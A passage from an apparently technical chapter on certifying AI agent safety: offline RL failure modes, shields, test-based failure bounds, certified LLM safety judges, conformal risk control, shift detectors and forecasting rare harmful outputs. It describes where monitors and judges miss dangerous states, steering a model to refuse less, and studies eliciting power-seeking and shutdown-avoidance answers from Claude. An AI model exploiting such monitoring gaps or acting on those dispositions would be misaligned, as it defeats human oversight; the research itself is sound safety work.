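Wider coverage can remove this protection. Suppose the company adds recordings of accidents in which operators deleted snapshots during backup failures. An agent with an accurate reward can learn from them how harmful the deletion is. But the disk-space reward counts these accidents as successes, and staying close to the data no longer rules the deletion out. Li and colleagues found that on datasets mixing recordings from several policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true one, because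 there were many ways to stay within the data and only some were good. Broader data make it possible to learn a better policy, but they also make the result depend more on the reward being right.

To measure how much protection its data provide, the company can train three agents, one each on zero, random and negated rewards. Li and colleagues divide the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst of the three agents' scores. If the best achievable score is 100 and the worst agent scores 80, the result is 5. A higher result means that staying within the data is enough to produce good behaviour. The test has to run in a simulator or on a test server because the agents may be dangerous.

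### How staying close to the data fails

Sometimes the log has no data on any action in the current state. Suppose the backup and paging systems fail together, which never happened in the log. Every action then has zero entries and the same penalty, so subtracting the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent picks the action with the highest extrapolated value, which is the deletion. The company can detect this problem before the agent acts, because even the smallest penalty for any available action is large, and can make the agent hand over to an engineer.

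The environment can also move the agent into an unfamiliar state, whatever the agent does. For example, a power cut might restart the servers with half of their disks missing. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticise CQL for suppressing only unfamiliar actions, because a series of familiar treatments can still bring a patient into a condition absent from the records. Their method draws a tight boundary around the logged state-action pairs and limits how often a policy may leave it. It also sets separate limits on vital signs, based on medical knowledge. On records of sepsis patients, the method reduced estimated mortality by 78% compared with the clinicians' decisions, although this figure was calculated from past data and not measured in a clinical trial.

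Such a boundary would discourage the server agent from causing unfamiliar states by restarting the backup service too often, but it cannot prevent power cuts. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that strictly avoiding unfamiliar states is often impractical when the environment can produce any state, so they aim only to stay within the data with high probability over a limited number of steps. The sign that the environment is pushing the agent outside its data is a growing share of unfamiliar states in deployment while the agent's actions remain ordinary.

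In other cases, a state looks safe even though harm is already unavoidable. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe but infeasible. For example, people collecting data from a robot stop it just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state contains no collision, but the robot's momentum would have caused one. On the servers, a runaway process might fill the disk faster than any of the agent's actions can free space. If engineers always stepped in by hand and the log ended there, every entry would look safe. In deployment, accidents would then occur several steps after states with a low estimated risk.

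Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained three existing safety algorithms on the rest. They then combined each with their own method, PROCO. A task counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
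| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

PROCO needs a written description of what is unsafe. It instructs a language model to turn the description into a program that marks unsafe states and states close to danger. PROCO checks the program against 100 real unsafe examples per task and has the language model rewrite it if the program misses any. It then learns a model of the environment from the log, simulates what could follow from logged states, and uses the simulated accidents to find the point from which harm is unavoidable. For the servers, someone would have to write down that losing the only copy of a snapshot is unsafe, and the description will leave out any danger that nobody thinks of.

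These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who also removed unsafe data from Safety-Gymnasium and mostly saw low costs. The two papers tested different algorithms, and Xue and colleagues did not include ATAC or PSPI. One possible explanation is that ATAC and PSPI give a low value to actions that lead out of the data several steps later, which would help in states just before a gap left by filtering. Both papers report trouble with circle tasks, where safe data end close to a boundary. In any case, filtering out accidents is not enough to make every offline algorithm safe.

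Finally, the uncertainty estimate itself can be wrong far from the data. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues requires a valid penalty for every pair of state and action, including those that never occur in the log. They prove that a certain formula gives such a penalty when rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features:

penalty = β × √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

φ is the list of the action's features, Λ adds up the products of the logged features (plus 1 on the diagonal), and β sets the scale. Apart from its scale, the penalty is the square root of the ridge leverage score from the last section, so it has the same weakness. With the three separate features used there, deleting the snapshots during a backup failure gets the same penalty as paging an engineer, so nothing looks unusual before the accident.

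No comparable proof exists for neural networks. Xue and colleagues first prove a theorem that assumes a level of accuracy for the learned model that, they write, is rarely achieved in practice. They then prove a weaker result that allows for model error. A partial test is to leave one kind of situation out of training, such as all failures of one storage product, and check whether the model's errors on it stay within the penalties. Passing this test would not show that the penalty is valid for situations that never appear in the log.

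### Limits on harm from a log without accidents

A shield is a filter that removes actions whose risk is too high, whatever their reward. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from logged data. They put an interval around the estimated probability of every possible transition. The margin comes from the first section's formula for a tested prediction rule, with n as the number of log entries for that state and action, and δ divided among all the transitions. They then assume the worst probabilities within these intervals and calculate the chance of reaching a target state before any unsafe one. The shield allows an action only if this chance exceeds 1−θ. With probability at least 1−δ over the data, every action it allows also meets this threshold in the real environment, so this guarantee limits harm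 directly, unlike those for pessimism.

The calculation requires outside knowledge of which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The list of transitions decides the result for the unlogged deletion. If it includes a transition from "delete during backup failure" to "data lost", the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and the shield blocks the deletion. If an engineer left that transition out, the calculation sets its probability to exactly zero, and the shield can allow the deletion even though no log entry supports doing so.

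The shield needs a lot of data where a transition to data loss is possible. With four states, three actions, two outcomes per action and 90% overall confidence, ten harmless entries for one action leave a margin of 0.56. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 31,000 entries for that action alone.

The theorem also assumes that at least one action in every state meets the limit. If none does, Galesloot and colleagues allow the action that comes closest, along with others of similar risk, but the guarantee no longer applies. The limit θ also doesn't cap the risk of a whole run, because the shield checks only whether a safe continuation exists after each action and ignores risks already taken. At θ = 0.01, an agent could take a risk of just under 1% a hundred times in a row, for a total risk of about 63%.

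In experiments on four small simulated problems, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a version of Pacman with 118,000 states, the average over the worst 1% of 1,000 runs with the shield was better than the average over all runs without it, at every dataset size. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a related shield from sampled transitions and applies it while the agent is still learning. This shield needs a safety specification and samples of the transitions relevant to it, but no model of the rest of the environment.

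Another approach limits a new policy's harm relative to a reference policy that is already in use. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn separate value functions for reward and harm, and estimate both pessimistically. They penalise the new policy only when its estimated harm exceeds that of the reference policy. Their theorem requires the log to cover the reference policy. Earlier proofs for safe offline learning required it to cover all policies, which Wei and colleagues call impossible when safety matters.

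This method needs a harm label on each log entry and a reference policy that is itself safe. The server operators could serve as the reference, since their failure rate is low. But the theorem allows the new policy's failure rate to exceed theirs by a margin that shrinks only with the square root of the log's size. With a million entries and the same illustrative figures as in the last section, that margin is about 82,000 accidents per million decisions. In tests on four simulated tasks, the method did better than the theorem guarantees. It was the only one of seven methods that stayed within the harm limit on all four, with an average harm of 0.51 against a limit of 1.

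### Learning without a penalty

Pessimism also has a drawback, because it penalises good unfamiliar actions as much as bad ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot-machine arms. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. If the penalty is large enough, a pessimistic agent chooses that arm forever, even if the second arm pays out every time. A Bayesian agent instead trains on many models that all fit the log but disagree about the second arm. It learns to try the second arm briefly and then keep whichever arm works better. If the second arm is worse, the agent loses only the payouts it missed during those few trials.

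Ni and colleagues built a practical algorithm on this principle and tested it on 33 datasets. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set records on 7 of the datasets. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage, where there is much room to improve on the logged behaviour.

The server agent could reasonably use this approach to choose between compression settings, where a bad trial wastes a few minutes. Deleting the only copies of a customer's snapshots is different because the agent cannot undo it. The algorithm maximises average reward and has no separate limit on harm, so whether it tries the deletion depends on how many of its models predict data loss and how heavily the reward penalises that loss. If all the models have learned from harmless deletions to predict that this one is safe, nothing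 in the algorithm discourages it.

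## Turning clean test runs into a bound on failure

The bounds for offline reinforcement learning predict a policy's behaviour from a log of other people's decisions. Even with a million log entries, they could not rule out tens of thousands of failures per million decisions. A company that already has a finished agent can get a much tighter bound by running it many times and counting the failures.

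### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the company runs its server agent on 10,000 test incidents, each with a full disk on a test server, and the agent never destroys data. Let p be the agent's true failure rate on such incidents. If the incidents are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1−p)^n. We exclude every p that would make this chance smaller than δ. The remaining values satisfy

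(1−p)^n ≥ δ, and therefore p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n. With 10,000 clean runs, p ≤ 0.0003. An agent at this limit would fail about 300 times in a million uses. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing 10,000 clean runs.

One failure in the 10,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.00047. To certify a failure rate of one in a billion, the company needs about three billion clean runs, which would take 95 years at one run per second. Methods that extrapolate to rarer failures need further assumptions, which the next section covers.

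### When the tests leave something out

The bound of 0.0003 applies only to incidents like those in the tests. Suppose the backup system was running in every test, but the agent will find it down in 0.1% of its decisions in deployment. The rest of deployment resembles the tests. In the inequality from the first section, we can then set C = 1 and u = 0.001:

deployment failure rate ≤ 1 × 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0013

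The uncovered share adds more than three times as much to the total as the certified rate does. If the company runs a million clean tests of the same kind, the certified rate falls to 0.000003, but the total is still just above 0.001.

Testing the dangerous state directly helps far more. Suppose the company switches off the backup system on its test server and gets 3,000 clean runs. The failure rate in that state is then at most 0.001. Since the state makes up 0.1% of deployment, it adds at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall rate. The total bound falls from 0.0013 to just over 0.0003. The bound from each test series has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. This works only if somebody thinks of the dangerous state and the test server behaves like the live one. The agent must also behave the same way in tests as in deployment, which a later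 section examines.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for a system trained on the same data

The zero-failure bound holds only if the company chooses its agent before the test. Suppose it instead tests 20 agents, each with a true failure rate of 0.0003, and keeps one that has no failures. Each agent has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the bound to ln(400)/10,000, or 0.0006.

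PAC-Bayes bounds extend this correction to systems trained on the same data used to certify them. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate system without using the data. Training then produces a posterior, a second distribution over candidates, which may put all its weight on one of them. The bound adds a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, usually their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

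*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a standard version. For error rates, it states that with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of n independent examples, every posterior satisfies

**true error ≤ observed error + λ/(8n) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ**

where λ is a positive number chosen in advance. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) classes such bounds as empirical, because they give a numerical certificate, and separates them from "oracle" bounds, which are mainly of theoretical interest.

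A common prior gives probability 2^(−k) to a system whose compressed description takes k bits. For a single system, KL is then k × ln 2, so each bit adds about 0.69 to the penalty. With 10,000 examples, an 80-bit description and the best λ, the bound is 0.054 even if the observed error is zero. In that error-free case, dividing δ among the candidates according to the prior reduces the bound to 0.0058, which is still 19 times the bound for an agent chosen in advance.

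Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the method to judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They took five existing safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, froze the original weights and trained a small add-on for each of four benchmarks. They then rounded and compressed the add-on, in one configuration to 80 bits. The table gives the range over the five models for their most compact type of add-on, with 95% confidence:

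| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Certified error | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 |

The certificates were informative only when the add-ons were compressed. The usual add-ons took at least 800,000 bits on BeaverTails, and their certified error was 1.000, which rules out nothing. With compact add-ons, the certified error on BeaverTails is within 0.02 of the measured error, so more data would hardly improve the certificates. The remaining error is mostly the judges' own, since they are wrong in about one case out of five or six.

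The certificate also doesn't separately limit how many harmful answers the judge misses. If 1% of all answers are harmful, a judge with a certified error of 0.17 could still label every harmful answer safe.

The certificate applies to deployment only if the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the judge will evaluate there, with the same answering model, sampling settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts. The mix may include attacks, but it changes if attackers change their methods, and Lamb and colleagues note that this requires a new certificate computed from newly labelled examples.

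### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts one setting, such as how confident the agent must be before it acts without an engineer, without changing the trained system. The company first fixes the agent, its confidence score, a loss between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a target α for the expected loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists two requirements for the setting: making it more cautious never increases the loss, and its most cautious value always meets the target. The only assumption about the data is that the n calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable.

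The company then adds up the loss that each setting would have caused on the calibration cases. In the form given by *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the rule selects the least cautious setting that satisfies

sum of losses/(n+1) ≤ α − 1/(n+1)

The term 1/(n+1) allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. The method guarantees that the expected loss on that case is at most α.

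If all n calibration cases are clean, the left side is zero and the condition becomes α ≥ 1/(n+1). **So n clean cases are not enough to certify an expected risk below 1/(n+1)**. For a lower target, the agent has to hand every decision to an engineer. This limit follows from exchangeability. Suppose exactly one of the n+1 cases would end in failure if the agent acted. That case is equally likely to be in any position, so with probability 1/(n+1) it comes last, and an agent that acts after n clean cases then fails.

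With 10,000 clean cases the limit is about 0.0001, a third of the zero-failure bound. It is lower because the guarantee is weaker, not because the evidence is stronger. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the next case, so a company with an unlucky calibration set may have a much higher risk than α. The zero-failure bound is correct for at least 95% of the test sets the company could have drawn.

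*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without the requirement about caution, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. On the servers, a setting that looks more cautious because it pages engineers more often may cause more harm if they get so many pages that they begin to ignore them.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured how often a limit on error can be certified for language models that extract names, fill in data records, answer questions or classify texts. The model releases an answer only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Certification means 90% confidence that the average error among released answers is at most a target, α. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. Three statistical bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 of them. In the main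 run, no certified combination exceeded its target on the test data.

Most of the other combinations failed because the model made too many errors to begin with. Let μ be its error rate before it withholds anything, and w the share of answers it withholds. At best, every withheld answer is wrong, so μ ≤ (1−w) × α + w. Rearranging gives

w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The largest model Kotte tested had an error rate of 0.24 on one name-extraction dataset. To reach a target of 0.10, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, however good the statistical method.

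For rare failures this minimum is low. A server agent that fails in 0.1% of cases could meet almost any target by handing over 0.1% of its decisions, but only if its confidence score identified exactly the right ones. A wrong status report from the monitoring service would be enough to make the score misidentify them.

Kotte's certificates require the calibration and deployment cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The model's error rate before any answers were withheld was at least 40% on every new dataset, so meeting the target would have required withholding a large share of them.

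### Average cases and particular kinds of case

The zero-failure bound, PAC-Bayes and conformal risk control all limit an average over cases, so an agent can stay within that limit and still fail every time it reaches some rare state.

A separate guarantee for each kind of case requires enough data of that kind. To certify an expected risk of 0.001 when the backup system is down, conformal risk control needs 999 clean cases from that state. If the backup is down in 0.1% of cases, random testing would take about a million runs to collect them, so in practice the company has to stage the failures. It also has to list the kinds of case in advance, and any kind it leaves out gets no separate guarantee.

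To see the difference, suppose a fleet of driverless cars has driven 100 million miles with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Several of the cars then drive into a section of freeway closed for construction, without injuring anyone.

The injury record is strong evidence about the average mile the cars have driven, if the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads in similar conditions. It does not show how the cars behave in closed construction zones, which could make up so few of the miles that even frequent errors there would hardly change the average.

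The incident at the closure shows that the cars can make a serious error in such a situation despite their good record. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The incident is consistent with the injury record, since the cars injured nobody. It also suggests that failures can come in groups, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure.

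### Why repeated runs and successive steps count for less

Tests of AI agents often have the same problem, because developers run many attempts at each task. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. The judge rejects attempts with low scores, approves those with high scores and leaves the rest to a person. A certificate should ensure, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among the automatic decisions stays within a set limit.

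A standard formula estimates how much information repeated attempts contain:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m−1) × ρ)

Here m is the typical number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task. In one collection of web tasks, ρ was 0.80, so 512 runs on 32 tasks were equivalent to only about 39 independent runs. The standard certificate, computed as if all runs were independent, allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases with an error budget of 20%. When Gan and colleagues repeatedly redrew the set of tasks, the error exceeded this budget in 17.5% of the draws, although the certificate's guarantee was at most 5%.

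The same correction roughly applies to the server agent. If its 10,000 clean runs are 100 repeats of each of 100 incidents, and ρ is again 0.8, they are equivalent to about 125 independent runs, so the bound rises from 0.0003 to about 0.024.

Gan and colleagues propose to resample whole tasks at random many times, calculate the judge's error rate each time, and certify a threshold only if a high quantile of these error rates is within the allowed limit. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the method certified a threshold whose true error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. With a limit of 10%, it certified a trained judge to decide 30% of cases on a set of tool-use tasks and 59% on a set of web tasks. Methods with an exact proof for a limited number of tasks certified no threshold on any of the real task sets.

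The new method is only approximately justified, though the approximation improves with more tasks. It also requires future tasks to come from the same population as the calibration tasks, and it is unsuitable for failures that never occurred in the tests. If all runs are clean, every redrawn set is clean too, so the estimated error is zero even with only ten tasks.

Dependence also arises within a single run, because an agent's later steps build on its earlier actions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half of the time. If the same coin toss decides both, they succeed together half of the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, they never do. Multiplying the two success rates gives a quarter in either case. The general formula for two steps with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation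 ρ is

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂) )

Suppose the agent's check of the backup system and its call to an engineer each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in a million times. If they have a correlation of 0.5, which a shared network fault might cause, both happen together about 500 times in a million.

The chance that a whole run succeeds is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all earlier steps did. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks. In both models tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all earlier steps had, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the success rate of whole runs. The same dependence means that many steps from one run contain less information than the same number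 from separate runs. The steps are also not exchangeable, since their order matters when each depends on what came before.

The simplest solution is to count whole runs. If the company has 10,000 clean runs of 100 steps each, it has 10,000 trials, not a million, and the bound is 0.03% per run. If it only knows that each step fails at most 0.03% of the time, it can add the rates for all 100 steps without assuming independence, which gives a failure rate of at most 3% per run. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists two open problems: estimating bounds from dependent agent records and providing guarantees that survive changes in deployment.

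### Checking the guarantee during deployment

A company may also want to keep checking results and stop testing as soon as they look good, but this invalidates an ordinary bound. If the company restarts its count after each failure without changing the agent, almost any agent will eventually produce 10,000 clean runs in a row.

Anytime-valid methods allow continuous checking. They work like a betting account that starts at 1 and grows when the system does better than the target failure rate α. Before each outcome, the method chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1−α). It then multiplies the account by

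- 1 + λα if the output is harmless,
- 1 − λ(1−α) if it is harmful.

If the true failure rate is α or higher, the account cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The company can therefore check the account as often as it likes and certify the system once the account reaches 1/δ.

At the highest stake, n clean runs bring the account to 1/(1−α)^n, so certification takes exactly as many clean runs as the zero-failure bound requires. However, a single failure permanently reduces the account to zero. At half that stake, a failure only halves the account, but certification takes about twice as many clean runs.

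*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies such accounts to specialised language models that keep learning after deployment, for example in a hospital. A fixed program, the verifier, checks every output. The method keeps one account for each confidence threshold and uses the most permissive threshold it has certified. If it has certified none, it releases nothing.

On eight benchmarks from fields such as medicine, law and finance, the error rate among released outputs stayed within its target in all 480 test streams. Khosravi and Huo report detailed results for targets between 5% and 25%, where the method released 29% to 72% of outputs. They also rearranged the data in 16 ways to imitate sudden shifts. Again no stream exceeded its target, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 arrangements, although the abstract describes it as non-refusing in every setting.

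The method requires that the model and its score are settled before each outcome, that the failure rate rises as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that drift within each period stays below a known limit. It does not require deployment to resemble earlier data. The theorem allows the error rate to exceed α by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more outputs. The method does not count harm that the verifier doesn't detect.

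The verifier also has to check withheld outputs. Kotte proves that if a system observes errors only in the outputs it releases, no method that releases anything can guarantee an error limit under arbitrary shifts. With feedback on all outputs, an anytime-valid monitor stayed within the target in all 16 transfers described above. For the server agent, getting this feedback means knowing whether a withheld deletion would have destroyed data. The company would need a reliable way to check whether other copies of the data exist, which its log doesn't record.

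Without such feedback, a shift detector can at least warn that the inputs have changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared a safety classifier's most recent scores with a set of reference scores. The detector finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold. In 800 tests across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, it succeeded 86.8% of the time, where success meant raising an alarm on the stream with a shift and staying quiet on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, the average detection delay was 39.7 inputs.

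These shifts were large because most of the new inputs were harmful prompts, while the reference prompts were benign. Leong also stresses that the detector responds to changes in scores, not to losses in accuracy. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic resembling a real service's, unless the threshold was recalibrated on such traffic.

An alarm also doesn't restore the guarantee. Leong tried to restore it by using estimated density ratios to give more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, the estimation separated old and new inputs perfectly, and every weight fell to its minimum. Compressing the inputs' internal representations beforehand improved the results on one kind of shift, but without a proof that the corrected predictions meet their target.

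Rare dangerous states are especially hard to detect in this way. If the backup system is down in 0.1% of decisions, a window of 100 decisions contains no outage about 90% of the time. Even over a long period, adding this state changes the cumulative distribution of scores by at most 0.001. The cumulative distributions of two samples of 100 scores typically differ by more than 0.1 even when both samples come from the same source, so the detector would not raise an alarm when the agent entered the state that its tests had left out.

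## Estimating failures too rare for testing to show

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, and narrowing the range by counting failures would require more runs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a service answering ten billion would receive about a hundred. Estimating such rates requires a measurement that is informative even when no test fails.

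Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can usually lead to a safe answer and occasionally to a harmful one. Let p(x) be the probability that input x leads to a failure. The failure rate in deployment is the average of p(x) over all the inputs the system receives. This average could be one in a million because one input in a million fails every time, or because every input fails once in a million attempts. On the servers, a rare input might be an incident in which two unrelated faults coincide, while a rare output might be the deletion of the wrong folder in response to an ordinary full disk. Testers can find a rare output by repeating the same input, but they have to try more inputs to find a rare one.

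Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing only one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times using randomly sampled words, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

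### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability of a query. Their method uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a large deployment:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
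4. Follow the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. In the Gumbel family, the upper tail shrinks exponentially, so each equal step up in score divides the share of queries above it by the same factor, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Of the other two families, one has a heavier tail and the other has a fixed maximum. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with the steady improvement of language models as developers use more computing power for training. This analogy motivates the assumption but doesn't prove it, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its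 forecasts are.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 incidents and estimates, for each one, the probability that the agent destroys data. The ten highest values range from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴:

| Share of incidents | Elicitation probability at least | Score ψ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | −2.91 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.22 | test |
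| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.83 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32 | −0.14 | forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 each time incidents become ten times rarer. Averaging p over the whole curve gives about 6 failures per million incidents. If the company ran each of its 1,000 incidents once, it would have a 99.4% chance of seeing no failure. Over 100,000 incidents, the chance of at least one failure is about 43%, although even the worst of them probably has an elicitation probability of only about 0.1. Jones and colleagues also observed in their data that the total risk can be high when no single query is very dangerous.

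### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, then gave the queries to four Claude models. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it.

The researchers also tested for misaligned actions by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used up to 100,000 different system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer.

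The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, chance of any harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
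| Misaligned actions, highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, share of prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough, but they improve with larger tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest value among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the highest misuse probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

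In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the keyword. The average error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later query did, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 three times out of four.

In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployment set was at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be an increase of six orders of magnitude.

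### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct the estimate for the change. They create this version with activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it writes. For harmful requests, they find the direction in these signals that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and partly remove it, so that the model refuses less often.

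Each response x then gets a weight:

weight = probability of x under the original model / probability of x under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of the weights of all harmful responses, divided by the number of samples. Offline reinforcement learning applies the same method, importance sampling, to logged runs, but here both probabilities are known exactly.

Suppose the original agent gives a particular harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered agent gives it half of the time. Each such response gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered agent, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original agent's actual rate. If the company took 500 samples from the original agent instead, it would have a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful response.

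The reduction in samples is smaller in practice because harmful responses and their weights vary. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. For most of the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 samples agreed well with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and it helped most where these were rare.

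The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 ordinary samples will probably contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a brute-force estimate of zero from the comparison.

An accurate estimate for one query may also be a poor guide to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. A company therefore has to consider rare inputs and rare outputs together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding precise single-query estimates into the forecast of Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues suggest the same for their own method.

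Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge harm. They also note that they tested it only on small, fixed sets of queries, in single exchanges, and with models that do not reason before answering.

### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

Reweighting also requires coverage, in that the altered model must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. If it can't produce one of them, that response has an infinite density ratio and the estimate leaves it out. Angell and colleagues prevent this by mixing the two models, so that a fixed share α of the probability at each word comes from the original.

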